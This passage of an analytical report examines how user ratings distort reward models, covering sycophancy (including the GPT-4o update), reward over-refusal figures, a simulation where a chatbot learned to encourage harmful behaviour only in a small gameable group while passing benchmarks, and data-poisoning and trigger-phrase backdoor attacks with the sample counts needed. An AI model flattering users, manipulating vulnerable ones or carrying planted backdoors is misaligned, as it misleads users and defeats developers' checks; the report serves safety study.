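The clear instructions get the highest reward, although 60% of raters would rather the chatbot refused. Any minority above one third would produce the same result. If the chatbot had written four muddled versions instead of one, a minority of just over one sixth would be enough, because the clear instructions would win more easy comparisons. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many near-copies of an answer, and that adding them can change the learned scores.

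Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that disagreement between raters is harmless if it adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every answer. The reward model then still ranks answers by their average value to raters. This condition fits careless users better than users who object only to refusals. They proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, however many it has. A company that sees 40% of votes go against a refusal can't tell from the votes whether hostile users or people with a sincere need cast them.

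A related ambiguity affects methods that try to learn which raters to trust. The same votes can be explained equally well by reversing every reward and treating every honest rater as a liar and every liar as honest. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) therefore has to assume that reliable raters are the majority. With that assumption, its method could turn consistently reversed ratings into useful ones in simulated control tasks. The assumption fails for the 1,200 ratings of refusals in the invented service, where honest users are the minority.

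An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how far honest raters can move a reward model. For half of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked raters to pick the more helpful answer, and for the other half it asked them to pick the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, where one answer was safe and the other was not.

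| Training data | Unsafe answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness ratings | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The helpfulness raters did what Anthropic asked, but adding their ratings to the harmlessness ratings raised the rate of unsafe preferences from 3.7% to 25.1%. Users who honestly press thumbs up for whatever helps them could have the same effect.

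### The 572 corrections in WildReward

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) closely resembles the invented service, but with real user feedback. The researchers trained a reward model on users' reactions in WildChat. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b read each follow-up message and judged how satisfied the user was with the previous answer. The researchers dropped neutral reactions and kept about 186,000 examples, each labeled from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction).

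While checking a sample by hand, the researchers noticed users complaining about answers that had rightly refused a request. They added a step called refusal validation, in which gpt-oss-120b judged whether each answer that had drawn a complaint was a refusal and whether the request was harmful. This step corrected 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset.

A second step, feedback mining, searched for neutral reactions close to praise on the same topic and relabelled about 12,000 of them as positive. This step was unrelated to refusals.

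To measure what the two steps contributed, Peng and colleagues retrained the model without them. The table gives the results on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The "should refuse" column covers harmful requests, where the refusal is the better answer, and the "should answer" column covers harmless requests, where the helpful answer is better.

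| Version | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps | 79.3% | 75.6% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| No feedback mining | 77.3% | 73.6% | 65.5% | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| No refusal validation | 80.0% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Neither step | 77.0% | 74.5% | 64.8% | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without refusal validation, accuracy on requests that the chatbot should refuse fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while accuracy on chat, mathematics and code changed by no more than one point. One would expect this pattern when false ratings make up a large share of the ratings on requests that should be refused but a tiny share overall. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, by contrast, far more errors, scattered at random, did much less harm to safety scores. The two studies used different tests and data, so the comparison is only rough.

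Peng and colleagues trained their model to estimate the probability that a user's satisfaction exceeds each level, and they used the expected level as the reward. Because they did not use the Bradley-Terry formula, the voting calculations above don't apply exactly, but complaints about good refusals lower the reward for refusing under either method.

### Damage or a moved threshold

Without the corrections from refusal validation, the reward model's accuracy on harmless requests rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. It wrongly scored a refusal higher on only 3% of these requests, compared with 28% for the full model. A developer whose chatbot refuses too much would welcome that part of the change.

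The reward model may still have recognised dangerous requests as well as before, but with a higher threshold for favouring refusal. A rough calculation can test this. Suppose the model in effect gives each request a danger score and favours refusal above some threshold, and that the scores of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width. The full model's accuracies of 90.4% and 72.0% then determine how far apart the curves are. If the curves stay the same and the threshold rises until accuracy on harmless requests reaches 97.0%, accuracy on harmful ones falls to about 50%.

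The measured figure was 28.5%. On these assumptions, the moved threshold explains about 40 of the 62 points lost, and a poorer ability to tell the two kinds of request apart explains the other 22. A developer could correct the threshold by adding a fixed bonus to the reward for refusing, but that would not improve the model's ability to tell the requests apart.

The 572 labels may not have caused the two curves to move closer together. By the same calculation, dropping only feedback mining pushed the curves together by slightly more, although that step did not target refusals. Dropping both steps harmed refusals less than dropping refusal validation alone. These results suggest that the refusal score is sensitive to many changes in the data, or varies from one training run to the next. The large shift in the threshold is better supported because it appears in both versions without refusal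 validation.

### What the ablation leaves open

Peng and colleagues give two conflicting descriptions of the test. In one, they excluded the corresponding data and retrained the model. In the other, valid refusals kept their negative labels because the step was skipped, which they say explains the drop.

The experiment measures the effect of 572 false ratings only if the negative labels stayed in. If the researchers deleted those examples, it measures the effect of losing 572 correct ratings. Deletion could also push the model against refusing, because the remaining complaints about refusals would mostly concern harmless requests that the chatbot should have answered. In either case, a few hundred examples had a large effect.

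The test also covers only one model, with 4 billion parameters. Peng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model too but report no such comparison for it. The study does not show what a chatbot would do after training on the uncorrected rewards. The researchers used WildReward to train a chatbot, and its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, but those benchmarks cover mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and writing, not refusals.

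The number 572 is probably low for a log of this size because the data came from the public version of WildChat, which leaves out conversations its creators judged toxic. A company working from its own raw logs would likely find more complaints about justified refusals.

### Why ordinary complaints can be enough

The result seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that refusals were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. If users don't complain about refusals especially often, it is unclear why their complaints would make a reward model score refusals lower.

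The counts are compatible, since refusals made up less than 1% of the WildChat answers that Liu and colleagues sampled, and 572 labels are 0.3% of Peng and colleagues' dataset. Most ratings of justified refusals could also be false even if users don't single out refusals. Peng and colleagues' counts imply that about 70% of their final labels are complaints of some kind. Every complaint about a justified refusal is false by the developer's standard, so if users complained about justified refusals at that rate, 70% of the ratings on them would be false.

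That would make refusals look average rather than bad, though. A reward model that learned only this would score about 50% on requests it should refuse. To score only 28.5%, it must also have learned that complying with such requests is better than average. The users Liu and colleagues saw praising such compliance are a likely cause. Users may also complain more about justified refusals than that study could show, since it included few refusals.

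### Hearts on Meta AI

In the nearest comparison from a commercial product, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Users do this for about one message in a thousand. The team chose a million answers for the training set so that 10% had a heart, and treated the rest as negative examples.

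The reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals. The team tried to filter such cases out of the training data with a small safety classifier, but this reduced the bias only slightly, and they kept the adversarial examples in. Peng and colleagues got a large effect from a few hundred corrections, possibly because they changed the labels on good refusals. Removing refusals without hearts still leaves the model with few examples of refusals that users liked.

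Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. All three also used a helpfulness reward and a safety reward based on expert annotators' judgments, with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Unsafe answers | Wrongful refusals | Helpfulness score | Change in hearts from users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 1.53 | – |
| 0.1 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 1.46 | +9.7% |
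| 0.3 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 1.28 | +28% |

The rate of unsafe answers on the team's adversarial prompts rose by little more than one percentage point, and tripling the weight on hearts did not raise it further. The separate safety reward probably kept most of the bias against refusals from affecting the model's answers, as the team intended. Deleting hostile users' conversations would not have removed this bias from the ratings, because polite users also rarely give hearts to refusals.

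## When ratings record the user's mood or pressure

Users who act in good faith and request nothing forbidden can still give false ratings because of their mood. Suppose an airline has just cancelled a traveller's flight, and she asks a chatbot about refunds. The chatbot correctly explains that her ticket doesn't qualify, and she presses thumbs down. Another user presses thumbs up on a dull dinner suggestion at the end of a cheerful evening of chatting. Both ratings depend more on how the user feels than on the answer. A reward model trained on many such ratings may learn to recognise contented users instead of good answers.

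### How mood gets into the reward

Let q stand for the quality of an answer, and m for everything about the user that was already true before the answer arrived, including mood. A simple model of a thumbs rating is then:

P(thumbs up) = sigmoid(m + q)

When a user compares two answers to the same prompt, their mood adds the same amount to both scores. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores, so the effect of mood cancels. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating applies to a single answer, so the effect remains. A reward model can then predict many ratings correctly by estimating the user's mood from their earlier messages, while making little use of the answer itself.

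A user's mood would do limited harm if it only changed every score by the same amount. Many reinforcement learning methods score several answers to the same prompt and favour those above the average, so they would still favour the same answers. The harm comes when the wording of an answer is a clue to the user's mood.

In an invented example, 900 calm users press thumbs up 80% of the time and 100 angry users 30% of the time, regardless of what the chatbot answers. The chatbot apologises in 10% of its answers to calm users and 50% of its answers to angry users.

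| Thumbs up from | Answers with an apology | Answers without one |
|---|---|---|
| Calm users | 72 of 90 | 648 of 810 |
| Angry users | 15 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| All users | 87 of 140 (62%) | 663 of 860 (77%) |

In this example, apologising doesn't change how any user rates an answer, but answers with an apology get fewer thumbs up because the chatbot apologises more often to angry users. If the reward model can't fully detect users' anger from the earlier messages, it will score apologies too low. It will likewise score phrases too high if the chatbot mostly uses them with happy users.

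Methods such as KTO can train the chatbot directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If angry users give almost every response a thumbs-down, this training pushes the chatbot away from whatever it usually tells angry users, including good answers.

Mood may also affect whether users rate a turn. In a coding assistant called Cider Chat, users rated only about 0.6% of turns, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). If users were annoyed on 10% of turns and rated 3% of those, but only 0.33% of the rest, the overall rate would still be about 0.6%, and about half of all ratings would come from annoyed users.

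*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes this bias from sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Sycophancy depends on how the answer relates to the user's stated belief, but a rater's state can influence a rating even when the user has no opinion on the subject.

### What Meta found when it predicted users' reactions

Meta ran into these problems with two models of user reactions, one that predicted whether a user would give a thumbs up and one that predicted whether the user would keep chatting. In a small study, both models' rankings of chatbot versions mostly matched those of a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. But Nie and colleagues found several biases in the two models that a chatbot could exploit if it were trained by reinforcement learning to maximize their predictions directly.

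The predictions depended too much on the mood of earlier turns and too little on the latest reply. If a user already sounded pleased, the next reply got a high score partly for that reason.

Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. This taught the models to reward farewells and flattery. Nie and colleagues compare the result to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

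Users also tended not to rate clarifying questions, and gave their thumbs up to the concrete answer that followed. The thumbs model therefore favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions, even though a good question may have made the later answer useful.

The balance of positive and negative reactions varied widely by type of use, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation. A model that scores replies can exploit this by recognising the type of use without judging the reply. This can do harm because a chatbot can change the subject during a conversation. If romantic chats drew better reactions, the chatbot could raise its score by flirting with someone who wanted help with a birthday message. Nie and colleagues do not report that this happened.

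The signal for continued chatting also counts a reply as a success when it provokes a hostile user into sending an immediate insult. By Meta's definition, someone who writes back at once to call the character an idiot has continued the conversation.

A failed release also made the team cautious. The reward model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on internal traffic. In a week-long test with real users, a measure of how much people chatted fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, where the chatbot exploits errors in its reward, but do not blame the thumbs model in particular. They then aimed to keep such win rates below 65%.

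For these reasons, the team used both models only to help rank candidate replies, not for direct reinforcement learning. Ranking limits how much a flawed score can change the chatbot. If the chatbot writes eight candidates and one is chosen by score, a reply it would write 1% of the time can make up at most about 8% of the choices. Reinforcement learning can make the same reply almost universal, unless the penalty for drifting from the starting version prevents it. A bias in ranking could still build up slowly, because Meta repeats the selection for each new version.

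### Whether pressure teaches a chatbot to give in

Users can also put pressure on a chatbot by insisting that it is wrong. If they rate it higher when it gives in, training could teach it to appease them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how biased comparisons produce a biased reward, which then changes the chatbot's behaviour. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarises the result, saying that the direction of the change depends on how agreement correlates with reward among the answers the chatbot already writes. To a first approximation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the others.

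A small difference in reward can double how often a chatbot gives in to mistaken users. Suppose it gives in 20% of the time before training, and giving in earns a reward 0.1 higher than standing firm. If the penalty strength β is also 0.1, training in theory multiplies the odds of giving in by e^(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7. The chatbot would then give in about 40% of the time.

An apology is weak evidence that a chatbot has given in. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how models respond when users dispute a claim. Models explicitly apologized in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones. But 58.7% of the replies with an apology still kept the original claim, compared with 68.1% of those without one.

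Models also differ in how they respond to pressure. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) compared sixty models and recorded whether each held its position or gave way, and how. The company behind a model accounted for 59% of the variation in how often models held firm while expressing empathy. More capable models gave way less often in all five of the ways recorded, although the correlation for giving way with an apology was only −0.17. The differences between companies suggest that training choices matter, but those differences could come from written guidelines or safety data as easily as from user ratings.

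### Apologies and the hostility that follows them

Zeng and colleagues studied what users write after a chatbot apologizes, using 721,020 pairs of a chatbot's reply and the user's next message from the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M. They searched the replies for apologies and the users' messages for hostile and coercive word patterns. Users' next messages contained such patterns after 3.16% of the 59,300 replies with an apology and after 1.66% of the other replies.

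That is about 15 extra hostile messages for every thousand apologies. But the two rates imply that only about 1,900 of roughly 12,900 hostile messages followed an apology.

The next table shows the difference as an odds ratio, where 1 means no association and 2 means the odds of a hostile message are twice as high after an apology. The measure of hostility is word patterns in the second column and the corpus's moderation labels for harassment and hate in the third. The 2.7 is calculated from the raw rates.

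| What the comparison takes into account | Word patterns | Moderation labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 1.94 | 2.7 |
| Refusals, hedging, reply length, and the conversation's length and stage | 1.56 | 2.19 |
| Also whether the user's previous message was hostile | 1.25 | 1.64 |

Hostile users tend to stay hostile, and chatbots may apologise to them more. Accounting for the user's previous message removes about half of the remaining association between apologies and later hostility when word patterns are used to measure hostility, and over a third when moderation labels are used. With the word patterns, refusals were more strongly associated with later hostility than apologies were, at 1.72 after the same adjustments.

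One of the hostile word patterns is "stop apologizing", which users have little reason to write unless the chatbot has apologised, so this pattern alone could create an association. But when Zeng and colleagues dropped the category containing it, along with two other unreliable categories, the odds ratio rose from 1.56 to 1.69. The moderation labels, which do not use the word patterns, also show the association.

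Even so, the apologies may not have caused any of the hostility, because a bad answer can lead to both. Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet formula, finds that it fails and politely says so. The chatbot apologises and offers a second formula, but that fails too, and the user swears at the chatbot. Leaving out the apology would not have fixed the formula. The adjustment in the last row doesn't account for the polite complaint, because it doesn't count as earlier hostility.

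In a sample of 60 replies flagged as apologies, 53 were genuine apologies, and 30 of those refused or failed to answer the question. Some users may therefore have objected to the missing answer and hardly noticed the apology. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to add or remove apologies at random while keeping the rest of the reply the same, as Zeng and colleagues recommend.

The evidence that preference training caused the apologies is weaker still. Zeng and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to offer a quick apology to appease users, but they did not compare any model before and after such training and had no ratings of the replies. The strength of the association was also unrelated to how often a model apologised, and Dolly, which apologised least, had one of the strongest associations.

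Across the 24 models with enough conversations, the relationship is reversed. Models that apologised more often tended to get less hostility after their replies (a correlation of −0.47). Zeng and colleagues think that well-trained models apologise politely, attract calmer users and frustrate them less. It is doubtful that they attract calmer users, because apology rates had almost no correlation (0.05) with hostility in users' first messages. Better answers alone could explain the pattern, although 24 models are too few to establish it.

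If a company treated the user's next message as feedback, training on these reactions would probably make its chatbot apologise less, because angry messages would count as complaints about the replies before them, and they follow apologies more often than they follow other replies. Training on hostile messages could make the chatbot more appeasing only if giving in drew better reactions than other replies to the same angry users, which the audit did not test.

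### A chatbot that treats 2% of users differently

A chatbot can also learn to give one group of users what that group rewards while treating everyone else well. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this in a simulation.

In the main experiment, a chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users with problems such as gambling, smoking or theft. Another language model played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. Most users rewarded sound advice. A minority, called "gameable" in the paper, gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged their harmful impulses. The chatbot saw notes on each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on it.

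The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 over several rounds. In each round, they labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs down, then trained on both with KTO. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while acting appropriately with the rest. In another example from the project, a trained chatbot told a pharmacist that taking medicine from work and selling it for gambling money was a clever plan.

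The selection step helps explain how so few users could have this effect. Only 6.25% of conversations became positive examples. If gameable users gave the highest ratings, their 2% of conversations could have made up as much as 32% of those examples. This assumes the selection covered all conversations together, as in the published algorithm.

The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even when its notes didn't describe anyone as gullible. In a follow-up where half of the users were gameable, the groups differed only in favourite colour. Gameable users had traits such as a lucky red armband, and the others had traits such as a blue stress ball. The chatbot learned the behaviour faster than when the notes described users as gullible, perhaps because that description made it more careful at first.

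In another version, the two groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. When the cue is unreliable, the chatbot also behaves harmfully toward some people who never rewarded that behavior.

Standard tests can miss harmful behaviour aimed at a small share of users. After training in which 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot scored about the same as the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Those benchmarks don't contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

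The gameable users in this simulation were exploitable, but they did not insult the chatbot or try to corrupt it, and none were real people. Williams and colleagues do, however, list deliberate steering by malicious users as one source of gameable feedback. Hostile users would be easy to identify from their messages, since insults are a much clearer cue than a red armband. If hostile users consistently rewarded a chatbot for giving in, it might learn to give in only to them, but the simulation did not test this.

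### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to ChatGPT in April 2025 is the best-known case of user ratings contributing to a problem in a real product. The new version of GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

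According to OpenAI's early assessment, the problem may have come from a combination of changes that had each looked helpful alone. They included the new reward based on thumbs ratings, and changes to memory and to how recent the training data was. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

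Adding a reward based on thumbs ratings can change which answer scores higher overall. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and the thumbs reward scores it 2 points above. With 20% of the weight on thumbs, the frank answer wins by 0.4 points. With 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. OpenAI does not give the weights it used.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but none of the release checks tested for sycophancy, and the other automated tests looked good. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new version. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, so a bias in users' ratings could affect both the training and the test meant to catch its effects.

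OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI didn't blame hostile users or deliberately false ratings in this statement or its later one. Ordinary users who liked being agreed with could have produced the bias. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

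### How users rate harmful conversations with Claude

Anthropic has since compared ratings with harm more directly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment, or lead the user to act against their values. They used an AI classifier to label more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025.

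Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms had a higher share of thumbs up than the average rated conversation, and this was true across all subjects. Many of these users had asked for what they got, such as a verdict on a partner or a message to send word for word.

Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs during the conversation. Users can give a thumbs up in these cases because they have not yet noticed the mistake. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice. Those users often expressed regret, for example about sending a message that Claude had drafted.

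This comparison is limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who choose to rate may also differ from those who don't.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models had the same preference. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to choose the best answer. Choosing from more answers changed the rate of harmful ones little. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not show the strong preference that the raw thumbs ratings might suggest, but it did not reliably penalise harmful answers either. The AI grader that labelled the answers was also inconsistent.

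### Whether assistants keep helping abusive users

In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in July 2026 and found that most did little work by the end. If preference training had taught the models to appease angry users, one might expect them to have kept working.

Each test conversation began with a harmless request about coding, facts, planning or writing. Over five turns, the scripted user moved from a neutral tone through frustration and insults to sustained abuse, while keeping to the same task. Each model had 48 conversations, half in English and half in Chinese. Three AI judges labelled every reply, and the majority label was final.

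In the table, the researchers used "left" when the assistant said it would not continue and offered no way to resume. They used "paused" when it stepped back in some other way, such as stopping until the user was ready. The remaining columns show whether the assistant said it was still available, did any visible work on the task, or objected to the user's tone. All figures are for the fifth reply.

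| Model | Left | Paused | Available | Did some work | Objected to tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 64.6% | 100% | 16.7% | 64.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 87.5% | 100% | 14.6% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6.2% | 83.3% | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.2% | 22.9% | 43.8% | 25.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 25.0% | 31.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 29.2% | 100% | 91.7% | 75.0% |
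| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.8% | 25.0% | 52.1% | 22.9% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27.1% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 37.5% |

Across all eight models, about 37% of the final replies contained work on the task, and only Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 usually continued it. Both Claude models always said in that reply that they were available but rarely did more of the task there. Gemini 3.1 Pro left the conversation half the time and never objected to the user's tone.

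Assistants seldom left before the end. None left in the first three turns, and they left at the fourth in only four of 384 conversations, compared with 62 at the fifth. In a smaller comparison, assistants left one of 64 conversations in which the user was frustrated but never insulting, compared with 11 of 96 abusive ones on the same tasks. The two sets of prompts also differed in other ways, so the insults may not explain the whole gap.

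Human coders agreed fairly well with the AI judges about when an assistant had left, but less well about when it had paused. The judges saw only the last message and reply, so they had more difficulty recognising work on a request from several turns earlier. Guey and colleagues did not record apologies or assess the quality of the work, so an assistant could have given in to the user without the labels showing it. The results also don't show whether the differences come from preference training, a company's instructions or other safety measures.

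If an assistant responds to abuse only by offering to resume later, and the user presses thumbs down, that rating isn't wrong unless the developer wanted the assistant to pause.

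## What a few coordinated users can do with false feedback

Someone who wants to change a chatbot through its ratings can write politely, ask about a single subject and repeatedly give the same false rating. They have no reason to insult the chatbot, so a count of abusive users would not include them.

Suppose 50 people agree to promote a hotel in a small town. Each gives a thumbs up to 20 answers that recommend it, however bad the answers are. If the service has a million other ratings, their 1,000 make up about 0.1% of the total. But if other users have left only 100 ratings on hotels in that town, the group supplies about 91% of the ratings on that subject. None of the 50 has written anything hostile, and 20 ratings from one person isn't suspicious.

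Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. In most studies of it, the attacker writes the training examples. An ordinary chatbot user can't do this, because the user chooses the question and the rating but the model writes the answer.

### An attacker with only prompts and ratings

Hillel and colleagues simulated this weaker kind of attacker, who writes prompts that sometimes lead the model to make a false statement and gives a thumbs up when it does. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary ones from a public dataset, trained the model on the mixture, and tested it without the attacker's prompts. Most of the results come from Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, trained with KTO.

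The researchers first tested a more powerful attacker, who could put examples directly into the training data, to find the most that false feedback could achieve. They poisoned 10% of the 2,000 examples. After training, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice tests and repeated it in 93% of answers to open questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Preference training can therefore change what a model presents as fact, as well as its tone, and a general test may not reveal the change.

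The next table shows what the attacker achieved with only prompts and ratings, again with 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000.

| False content | Training method | False option chosen in multiple choice | False content in open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | KTO | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts | Little change |
| Fake financial news | KTO | 80.7% | Little change |
| Insecure computer code | KTO | 53% | 60% |
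| Invented animals | DPO | 11% | 5% |

The multiple-choice tests had two options, so a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time. Zephyr chose the false statement about an invented animal in 5% of tests before the attack and 51% after it, going from almost always rejecting the statement to doing no better than chance. The fake news result is less dramatic than it looks, because the model already chose the false headline in 34% of tests before poisoning.

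The attack mostly failed on open questions, which are what most people ask a chatbot. When asked about invented animals and fake news, the model went back to its original answers, even in tests with up to 40% poisoned examples. It took 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 for false content to appear in 16% of answers.

Insecure code was the exception. The attacker rewarded programs that skipped a standard security check, and the trained model skipped it in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier than replacing what it has learned. If they are right, the greatest danger is in a chatbot's existing bad behaviours, which may be hard for users to notice.

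Hillel and colleagues describe the DPO and KTO results as comparable, but DPO's 11% is far below KTO's 51%. *LLM Hypnosis* therefore shows that the attack can work with KTO, but gives only weak evidence that it works with DPO. The researchers did not test a live service, whose owner may filter ratings or combine them with other rewards.

### What the model is already likely to write

An earlier experiment helps explain why open answers were harder to change. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a chatbot praise or criticise a named company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, when answering unrelated questions. Their attacker could write whole comparisons, including both answers.

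The researchers added 3,500 poisoned pairs (about 1%) to a dataset of 349,000 comparisons from Reddit, and 2,000 (about 4.6%) to a dataset of 44,000 comparisons from Anthropic. They then trained reward models on the poisoned datasets and compared them with models trained on clean data.

| Dataset | Planted answer beats the original good answer, clean reward model | Same, poisoned reward model | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, clean | Same, poisoned |
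|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 64.7% | 89.8% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Anthropic | 22.2% | 87.8% | 71.8% | 71.8% |

On the Reddit data, even the clean reward model usually gave the planted answers the higher score, so the poisoning accounts for only part of the high figure. The change was much larger on the Anthropic data. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed the same in both cases, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the poisoning.

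Baumgärtner and colleagues then used each poisoned reward model to train a chatbot. For every prompt, the chatbot wrote 32 answers, and the highest-scoring one became a training example. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment, and praise was easier to plant than criticism. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 10% of top-ranked answers contained the planted message and the rate was rising.

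The researchers also used the poisoned data for supervised fine-tuning, which trained these chatbots to write the planted answers. A user who only rates answers can't do that. The attack worked whenever the chatbot mentioned the target in the desired way in more than 5.3% of its answers before the reward model was used. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can reach only the reward model would probably need a target that the chatbot already mentions about that often.

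A reward model can only promote answers that the chatbot writes. If the planted message appears in 5.3% of the chatbot's answers, at least one of 32 answers will contain it for about 82% of prompts. If it appears in one of every 10,000 answers, that share falls to about 0.3% of prompts, so even a reward model that scores the message highly will rarely have a chance to promote it.

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* gets around this by asking the model for the false statement. Zephyr produced it in 68% of attempts, and Qwen, a second open model, in about 47%. But the model then learns to prefer the statement in answers to odd prompts, so the attack works only if that preference carries over to ordinary questions.

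Even when the attacker writes the answers, a preference learned in training may carry over only partly to what the model writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 10% of the pairs used for DPO favoured answers with uninvited criticism of AI. The attack succeeded in 30% of tests on one model and 7% on another. The models had learned to some extent to rank the planted answers higher, but they wrote such answers much less often than their rankings would suggest.

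### Whether 10% is a realistic share

Most of the results in *LLM Hypnosis* come from a training set in which one rating in ten was false. To reach that share in a service with a million honest ratings, attackers would have to add about 111,000 false ones, which would take more than 5,500 accounts at 20 ratings each. But if the effect depends on the number of false ratings rather than their share, the 200 used in the experiment would be enough, and ten accounts could supply them.

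Hillel and colleagues think the number of poisoned examples matters most. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news in 73% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 34% before the attack. They suggest that ordinary feedback does little to cancel the false ratings because it concerns other subjects.

That test used a 1% share of false ratings, which would be about 10,000 ratings in the million-rating service. The same 100 false ratings among a million would be 0.01%, a hundredth of the smallest share in the experiment. The result also comes from multiple-choice questions, where the attack worked best.

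### Why 250 documents can be enough in pretraining

The best evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data comes from pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in which a particular phrase was followed by gibberish. This kind of attack aims to create a backdoor, a hidden response in a model that behaves normally until someone uses the phrase.

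The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave no visible protection, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. They taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger phrase. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

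The design of this second experiment matters for user feedback. The clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions without the trigger, which gave the model no reason to refuse. The researchers also always included as many harmful requests answered with refusals as poisoned examples, but those requests had no trigger either. So however large the dataset became, every example with the trigger taught the model to comply. In the pretraining experiment, too, presumably nobody else had written documents with the attacker's phrase followed by sensible text.

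If a group gives thumbs down to justified refusals, other users' correct ratings of similar refusals push the other way, so the effect depends partly on the group's share of all ratings of such refusals. If the group picks a subject that nobody else asks about, no honest ratings counteract the group's, and the case is more like that of the trigger phrase.

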